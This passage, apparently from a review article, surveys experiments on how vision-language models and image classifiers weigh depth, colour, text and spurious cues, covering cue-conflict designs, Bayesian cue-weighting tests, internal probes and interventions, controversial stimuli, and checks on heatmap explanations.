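| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4 | 18.8 | 43.5 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 6.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.2 | −4.6 | 16.1 | 28.0 | 53.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.0 | −19.4 | −16.2 | 56.5 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 14.6 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 75.5 | 86.6 | 51.7 |
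| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0 | −12.4 | −12.2 | 92.7 | 81.2 | 81.1 |

Writing out its reasoning raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 63.7% to 68.4% because the model relied less on a misleading cue and more on the valid one. Qwen3-VL-8B overcorrected after reasoning, and its height effect became negative, meaning it more often placed the higher shape in front.

The two VLMs that were best at using occlusion both became less accurate, but for different reasons. Qwen3-VL-32B made less use of occlusion in the relations it wrote, and its answers followed those relations. Molmo-7B-D wrote relations that were more accurate than its direct answers, but then drew the wrong conclusion from them. When the study inserted the true statement that one shape was in front of another, Molmo correctly answered 99% of questions that repeated the statement, but only 17% of those that asked whether the second shape was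 behind the first. A regression on the final answers alone would make Molmo's faulty inference look like a loss of visual sensitivity.

A VLM's written reasoning can also act as a cue. A related experiment with 200 pairs of scenes kept the VLM's reasoning, minus its conclusion, and replaced the image with its twin. The two factors were the image (original or twin) and the text (absent or present). For Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the images changed the probability of the original answer by 62.3 percentage points without the text and by 8.4 points with it. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 8.4 − 62.3 = −53.9 points.

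Text and image effects that simply add on the probit scale could produce an interaction this large, so it does not show that the text stops the image from having any effect. Without text, the image moves the probability between about 0.19 and 0.81, or 0.88 probit units to either side of zero. If the text added about 2.25 units in favour of whatever it stated, the probabilities for the two images would be about 0.999 and 0.915, a difference of 8.4 points. The text's effect would then be about two and a half times the image's, but the image would still affect the probability.

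Results from photographs fit a stronger form of text dominance. When the study mirrored photographs, swapping left and right, the seven small VLMs' answers shifted to match by an average of 69.6 points without text and 3.4 points with it. In the 125 cases where the written relation was false for the original photograph, the image never led a VLM to correct it.

Some models do return to the image. On the harder set, exchanging the image shifted the answers of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon toward the new image by 74 to 92 points, even though the models' own text contradicted it. The effect was 1 to 4 points for Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4. The study queried these three with reasoning switched off, so the difference may depend on whether a model reasons again before it answers.

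### Nine depth cues in pairs

*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* uses a larger factorial design in a dataset called O3-D. Each rendered scene contains five objects of the same kind on a level surface. Four are identical, and the fifth, the target, is either 10 to 100% larger and farther away, or smaller and nearer. From one camera position, the target's size and distance cancel out, so all five objects appear equally far away.

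The software starts from this view and adds cues one at a time or in pairs. Raising the camera introduces height in the frame. Moving it sideways makes one object partly hide another. Moving the target along the line of sight changes its apparent size. Haze, shadows, surface texture and a wider lens aperture add further cues, and objects of well-known size add the cue of familiar size. Linear perspective appears only together with height, because raising the camera produces both.

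The dataset includes 1,443 rendered images with none of these cues, 13,746 with one cue and 21,556 with two. Photographs bring the total to 37,110 images, with 147,552 image-question combinations. The other eight cues can form 28 pairs, and the design contains all four conditions needed to compute an interaction for each pair.

The VLM has to say whether the target is closer or farther than the other objects. Twelve VLMs scored between 47 and 56% overall, and none did better than chance. Comparing the objects in depth maps from the depth network Depth Anything V2 gave more accurate answers than the VLMs did. Written reasoning and solved examples did not significantly help the five VLMs tested with them. The newest models tested included GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so these scores are weak evidence about current frontier models.

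Scores this close to 50% are not enough to determine which combination rule a VLM uses. If a VLM is right on 50% of the images with neither cue and 56% of those with both, the following results are possible.

| Rule | Neither cue | Only one cue | Both cues | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cues help only together | 50 | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Either cue is enough | 50 | 56 | 56 | −6 |
| The gains add | 50 | 53 | 56 | 0 |

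If the images are spread evenly, each pair of cues has about 770 images with both cues, and each single cue has about 1,500. The contrast for one VLM then has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way. Even with a VLM at the top of the observed range, a researcher could barely distinguish adding from either of the other two rules.

For a VLM that scores 50% in every condition, the contrast is zero because there is no effect to combine. The VLM might ignore the image, always answer "closer", or misunderstand which object the question is about, although the main comparison reduces the last risk by marking the target with a red circle. The results do count against the possibility that these VLMs can order the objects reliably once they have two of the cues.

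The answer format may hide weak effects. In early trials the researchers also offered "not sure", but they removed the option because the VLMs almost always chose it. A VLM that has to guess may give mostly the same answer regardless of the image. For open models, the probabilities of the two answers could show whether a cue makes one answer more likely even when it doesn't change the choice, as recorded scores did for Alavi's classifiers.

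The condition without cues is also not entirely neutral, because equal apparent size is itself a cue to equal distance, as Massaro pointed out about Bruno and Cutting's displays. An image with only the height cue therefore contains a mild conflict. Adding the size cue removes it, so an interaction between size and height in O3-D could come partly from the baseline.

### Weighting an image against text

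Cue weights are easier to judge when the answer is a number and the researcher knows how reliable each cue is. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on three tasks that could use images, text or both. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. A fourth task, estimating the duration of a conversation, used only text.

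For each task with two kinds of input, the researchers measured a model's errors with the image alone, the text alone and both together. They calculated the error that the best weighted average of the image-only and text-only answers would have, and divided it by the model's error with both inputs. A value below 1 means the model did worse than this average.

For example, suppose a model makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 on text and 0.10 on images. The ideal weights are 0.96 for the text and 0.04 for the image, which give a combined error of 0.0196. If the model weighted the two equally, its error would be 0.051, for an efficiency of 0.38, and it would be less accurate than with the text alone.

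A model can be accurate with one type of input and still combine inputs poorly. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini answered almost perfectly from text but combined text and images inefficiently. It was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could not switch off completely, which may partly explain its success with text. Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, did best in all three tasks when it had both text and images.

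They also measured how much each model shifted its answers towards the middle of the range it had seen. An ideal observer does this more when an image is blurred, because the image then deserves less weight relative to prior expectations. On the Bayesian Consistency Score, a model gains a point if the weight of its prior expectations rises or stays the same after a change that should raise it, and loses a point if the weight falls. It gets no point if it almost ignores the stimulus. With five changes in three tasks, the score ranges from −15 to 15.

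More accurate models generally showed stronger signs of Bayesian behaviour. But the score counts only the direction of a model's adjustment, so a model that adjusted its weight by a tenth of the ideal amount would score the same as one that adjusted it perfectly. Some of the experimental changes were instructions, such as telling the model that its measurements were noisy. A model might respond to these using the instruction alone, without estimating the noise from the image.

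Xie and Alanwar measured the size of the adjustment. Their images showed a ruled line from 0 to 1, with a position marked by a red blob at one of six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the position either exactly or as an interval of one of five widths. Crossing the two cues produced 36 conditions with 250 trials each. The sentence was based on a position that differed from the one in the image by at most 0.10, but the interval was not always centred on that position. They regressed the answers on the position in the image and the midpoint of the interval to estimate the weight of the image in each condition.

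To calculate the ideal weights, they measured each VLM's errors with the image alone and the text alone. They then compared the observed and ideal weights across the 36 conditions. A slope of 1 means the observed weight changes as much as the ideal one, and a slope of 0 means the VLM does not adjust its weights.

| VLM | Slope if the text error follows a bell curve | Slope if every value in the interval is equally likely |
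|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Two VLMs score close to ideal under the usual formula but clearly fall short under the other formula. A sentence that places the marker between 0.4 and 0.6 gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.57, yet the usual formula treats the middle of the interval as the most likely position. An observer who sees the marker fairly clearly at 0.57 should answer about 0.57. The second column is therefore the better standard for this experiment, although both columns rank the VLMs in nearly the same order.

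As in the experiment with sight and touch, the weights alone don't show whether a VLM averages the cues or switches between them. But between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval, which suggests that the VLMs often switched.

Some of the conflicts may have encouraged this. In 39% of the conflict trials, the position in the image lay outside the interval stated in the sentence, so the two could not both be right. Ideal weights assume that both describe the same position with some error. The prompt included this assumption, but a person might reasonably reject either the image or the sentence when they contradict each other.

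The VLMs also departed from the ideal at both extremes of image quality. Removing the ruler made the image hard to read, and five VLMs gave it an average weight of 0 to 0.07 when the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20. With a clean image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, which Xie and Alanwar consider too high. When the prompt no longer told the VLMs to combine the two sources, InternVL3.5-8B's slope rose from 0.35 to 0.52, while Idefics3-8B's fell slightly to 0.21.

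### Purple bananas and blurred cameras

In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar tested how a VLM answers when an object's colour in the image conflicts with the usual colour the model has learned. They recoloured objects in photographs, for example turning a banana purple, and then reduced the colour of the whole picture in steps. The question referred either to "the banana" or to "the object" in a marked box. If knowledge about bananas affects the answer, naming the banana should make "purple" less likely.

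The image was the main influence on the answers. With clean images, the six VLMs named the colour shown 64 to 79% of the time. Naming the object in the prompt lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09. For objects without a usual colour, such as cars and cups, it left the probability unchanged or raised it by up to 0.09, so the longer or more specific wording is unlikely to have caused the drop.

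Naming the object had a clearly larger relative effect when the colour was faint, but there is little sign of an interaction on the probability scale. At intermediate levels of colour, it lowered the probability of naming the colour shown by 0.02 to 0.09, much as it did with clean images. That probability was already lower at these levels, so a similar loss was a larger share of it. In five of the six VLMs, the relative loss grew from 6–12% with clean images to 10–36% at the fourth level.

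Xie and Alanwar also compared these answers with a Bayesian prediction, but dropped the comparison because the prediction was off by up to 0.32 for objects without a usual colour, where prior knowledge should not matter.

One of their robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT, gives a simpler example of a combination rule. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, it succeeded in 97% of trials. The researchers also degraded the instruction and the camera images in these scenes. With clear images and only the content words of the instruction, the policy still succeeded in 74% of trials. With the full instruction and the strongest camera blur and noise, it succeeded in 11%. That blur and noise reduced success by about the same proportion at every level of instruction quality.

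The 74% would therefore fall to about 8%. Degrading the camera lowers the rate by 86 percentage points with the full sentence and 66 with the content words, an interaction of 20 points. The proportional loss is the same in both cases, so the effects of image quality and instruction quality multiply. One would expect this if the robot needs the instruction to choose the task and the camera to carry it out.

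## What responses to images leave undecided

A VLM whose answers about distance depend on an object's height in the frame may have computed the true distances without using them, or it may never have computed them. Its answers are the same in both cases, so we can't determine which is true from an experiment that records only answers.

### Depth information that does not reach the answer

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen looked for unused depth information by combining a cue-conflict experiment with measurements inside the models. They asked eleven VLMs from five families which of two simple solids was closer to the camera in rendered scenes of a room with a checkerboard floor. In consistent scenes, the closer solid is larger and lower in the picture. In size conflicts, the closer solid is smaller, and both are at the same height in the picture.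 In height conflicts, the closer solid is higher, and both have the same apparent size. Haze, the light at the camera, the floor and the walls still indicate the true order.

Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 94.4% of the consistent scenes, 50.2% of the size conflicts and 42.8% of the height conflicts. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell to 7.4% on height conflicts. For eight of the eleven VLMs, height conflicts lowered accuracy more than size conflicts did. Conflicts lowered accuracy less in photographs with measured distances, where Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.2% on consistent pairs of objects, 77.5% on size conflicts and 75.0% on height conflicts. Height is also the more reliable cue in these photographs. When two objects clearly differed in height, the lower one was closer 76.3% of the time, but when they clearly differed in size, the larger one was closer only 58.1% of the time.

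To find out whether the VLMs represented the true order, Zou and Marttinen averaged the internal states of the image patches that belong to each object, giving $c_A$ and $c_B$. They then trained a probe to find a direction $v$ for which

$$z = v^{T}(c_A - c_B)$$

is positive if object A is closer and negative if object B is. The training scenes were ones in which neither size nor height predicted distance. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this readout was right on 99.0% of the height conflicts, more than twice as often as the model's answers. When a grey picture replaced the scene, the readout was right only 63% of the time, so it depended largely on the image.

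A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its answer. To test whether the model used this signal, the researchers strengthened it and let the model finish its computation. They added a multiple of $v$ to the states of the object that the readout identified as closer and subtracted it from those of the other object, without using the correct answer to choose between them. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% on height conflicts and from 50.2% to 90.8% on size conflicts. Random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the edit pushed the answers the other way. Telling the model not to rely on the two cues lowered its accuracy on height conflicts to 36.0%.

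The table shows accuracy before and after the edit for seven of the nine VLMs on which they tried it.

| VLM | Height conflicts, rendered | Size conflicts, rendered | Height conflicts, photographs | Size conflicts, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4 | 50.2 → 90.8 | 75.0 → 80.6 | 77.5 → 78.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0 → 84.4 | 34.6 → 85.0 | 69.4 → 77.8 | 75.6 → 76.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0 | 42.0 → 83.6 | 46.5 → 61.8 | 53.1 → 65.1 |
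| InternVL3-8B | 23.2 → 48.6 | 44.2 → 73.2 | 54.9 → 53.5 | 66.5 → 68.4 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 → 32.2 | 39.0 → 44.8 | 63.2 → 63.2 | 70.8 → 70.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 → 37.6 | 43.2 → 51.8 | 39.6 → 38.2 | 60.3 → 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 → 57.0 | 32.6 → 53.4 | 52.8 → 47.2 | 64.1 → 57.4 |

The edit barely helped InternVL3-38B and Gemma-4-12B, and it made both Gemma models worse on photographs. Yet a probe could read the depth order from Gemma-4-12B almost perfectly in rendered scenes. So even when a probe can read information from a model, this edit may not bring it into the model's answer.

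The successful experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B in rendered scenes added a vector as long as an average internal state, so it shows that later layers respond to a very strong depth signal, but not how much the signal contributes at its normal strength. The readout may also reflect something simpler than distance, such as haze, since the hazier of two solids was always the farther one. Haze can't be the whole explanation, though, because the readout was still right on 82.6% of the height conflicts in photographs.

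Misleading height often makes Qwen3-VL-8B's answers wrong. This behavioural result holds regardless of what the probe detects, and anyone who relies on the model's answers needs to know it. The internal measurements matter more for repairing the model, because a model that already represents depth may need different training from one that does not.

### Rules that agree on the test images

Two rules can also produce the same output for every image in an experiment. For example, averaging with a high cutoff matches the AND rule unless the images include intermediate cue strengths.

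Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, automated the search for images that separate competing explanations. They wanted to know which of several networks best predicted how people classify images. In its simplest form, their score for an image $x$ is

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(y_a \mid x),\; p_B(y_b \mid x)\,\}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that networks A and B give to two different classes, $y_a$ and $y_b$. If A is 90% confident that the image shows a 7 and B is 80% confident that it shows a 3, the score is 0.8. The software starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Whatever a person then sees in the image, at least one of the networks has predicted it wrongly.

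Thirty people judged 100 ordinary handwritten digits and 720 such images, made with nine networks trained on handwritten digits. A generative model, which learns what each digit looks like, predicted their judgements best overall, but conventional classifiers did better on the ordinary digits alone. Many of the images made with two conventional classifiers looked meaningless to people, which is evidence against both networks. No network predicted people's judgements as well as other people did.

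The choice of images made a similar difference for faces. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. People ranked pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. No two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted the rankings for randomly generated faces seen from the front, but two networks did clearly worse than the other four on pairs chosen to make the networks disagree.

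If two networks assign exactly the same images to each class, neither controversial images nor any other experiment on their answers can tell them apart. Researchers have to intervene inside the networks, as the visual anagram study did by restricting attention. A failed search for controversial images is some evidence that two networks agree, but not proof, because the software may have got stuck. The search also takes more computation as the number of classes grows. For each pair of networks, ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of classes, and the 1,000 ImageNet classes give 999,000.

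How researchers select images also affects what the scores mean. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of four adversarially trained classifiers would assign it to different classes. Sixty people chose between the two classes. Each classifier predicted people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it, while the majority choice of other people predicted them 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

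The experiment's design nearly guaranteed that the classifiers would score close to chance. Each choice people made agreed with exactly one of the two opposing classifiers, so the four scores had to average about 50% however closely the classifiers resembled people. The scores show only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. A better test used 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

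The same kind of search could help explain a network. The network would replace the people, and combination rules fitted to its responses would replace the competing networks. For example, adding and random switching explained Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about overlapping shapes equally well, so software could look for scenes where the two rules predict different answers. But the rule that best predicted the network's answers to those scenes could still be wrong, because the correct rule might not be among those tested.

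### Cues that nobody thought to test

The list of cues can also be incomplete. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) added a cue that few experimenters would look for. They took small photographs from ten classes, enlarged them to 224 by 224 pixels, and replaced one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour depended on the class, with slight random variation.

VGG-16 and ResNet-101 learned to classify new pictures almost perfectly when a planted pixel indicated the correct class. When the pixel indicated the wrong class, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Without the pixel, VGG-16 was close to chance and ResNet-101 did somewhat better.

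A VGG-16 that had already learned to classify unaltered photographs with nearly 90% accuracy still switched to relying on the pixel when further training included it. Even when only 90% of the training pictures contained the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network never trained on it.

An experimenter who altered the shape or texture in these pictures but left the pixel alone would find that neither change mattered much, but wouldn't learn why. Researchers may also overlook such cues when choosing which ones to test. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, found that people in an unfamiliar learning task focused on shape and overlooked many other features, even when those features were more informative.

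Real datasets can contain unplanned cues of this kind. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to distinguish genuine photographs in product reviews from AI-generated ones. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 on new images. But the genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score dropped to 0.7254.

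The researchers first tried to fix the detector by retraining it with the generated images converted to WebP and the genuine ones left unchanged. This replaced one unwanted cue with another, because only the generated training images now had traces of the conversion. The retrained detector gave generated files in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated. Applying the same final conversion to both classes worked much better.

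Experiments can at least show that a cue is missing from the list. If removing every listed cue hardly affects a network, the network must be using another cue. Landy and colleagues similarly suspected an uncontrolled cue when two measured weights added up to less than 1, but neither result shows which cue is missing.

### From heatmap to experiment

Heatmaps can suggest cues to test because they don't require a list of cues in advance. In the pictures with a planted pixel, the score should drop sharply when a small grey square moved across the image covers that pixel. Brendel and Bethge's maps highlighted fingers as evidence for a tench, which a researcher could test by editing the fingers out. Maps are less likely to reveal that a model relies on file format, because compression leaves traces across the whole image.

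A candidate explanation still needs to be tested. According to *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (2021), researchers used early visualisations that highlighted parts of objects to argue that networks rely mainly on shape. The cue-conflict experiments later challenged that view. *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly argues that a network that classifies birds uses body plan more than texture, and cites Grad-CAM maps covering the whole bird as support. Plumage also covers the whole bird, so the maps are consistent with either cue.

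In brain research, *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) first maps the regions that respond strongly to a concept, then tests whether the concept itself is responsible. It uses a model of brain activity to predict responses to images containing the concept, edited copies without it, and images of things that tend to occur with it. Without these comparisons, a large share of the identified regions would have been false positives. Because the responses are predicted, new brain scans would be a stronger test.

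Software can also search for cues without heatmaps. *SpurLens* (2025) ranks possible misleading cues by how a VLM's accuracy differs between photographs with and without them. For the VLM LLaVA and the target "bird", the top cue was "feeder". In one photo collection, the VLMs reported absent objects at least five times as often when a strong misleading cue was present. Photographs with feeders may differ from the rest in other ways, so the next step would be to add a feeder to a picture without birds and see whether the model's answer changes.

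### Averages and single decisions

A heatmap is meant to explain a model's output for one image, while most of these experiments report averages over many images. For instance, an average weight of 0.5 for size doesn't show whether a network gives size half the weight in every image or relies on it entirely in half of them and ignores it in the rest.

Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in a model's accuracy. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened the depth signal in InternVL3-38B, some of its answers on height conflicts in photographs changed, but its accuracy on them stayed at 63.2%.

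Kuturin and colleagues report a case in which the median result is misleading. They tested their improved detector on 3,000 images, each compressed in eight different ways. For the median image, the estimated probability of being AI-generated varied by only 0.0001, yet compression moved 33.0% of the images across the threshold between "genuine" and "generated". A customer whose refund depends on one photograph needs to know whether that photograph is among the 33.0%.

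An experimenter can test how cues affect a model's output for a particular photograph by altering that photograph. For an ordinary classifier, four versions are enough to calculate the contrast between two cues. Photographs are harder to edit this way than rendered scenes, and the editing itself may affect the output. To check for this, Wang and Lu compared their edits to a cue in individual images with sham edits and with edits to unrelated regions.

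Heatmaps for single images need a similar check. Kuturin and colleagues tested whether deleting the region a map highlights changes the detector's score more than deleting a random region. For the improved detector, 12 of 17 kinds of map passed on photographs with local AI edits, and 8 passed on fully generated images. For the detector from the first repair, which classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as genuine, no kind of map did measurably better than random.
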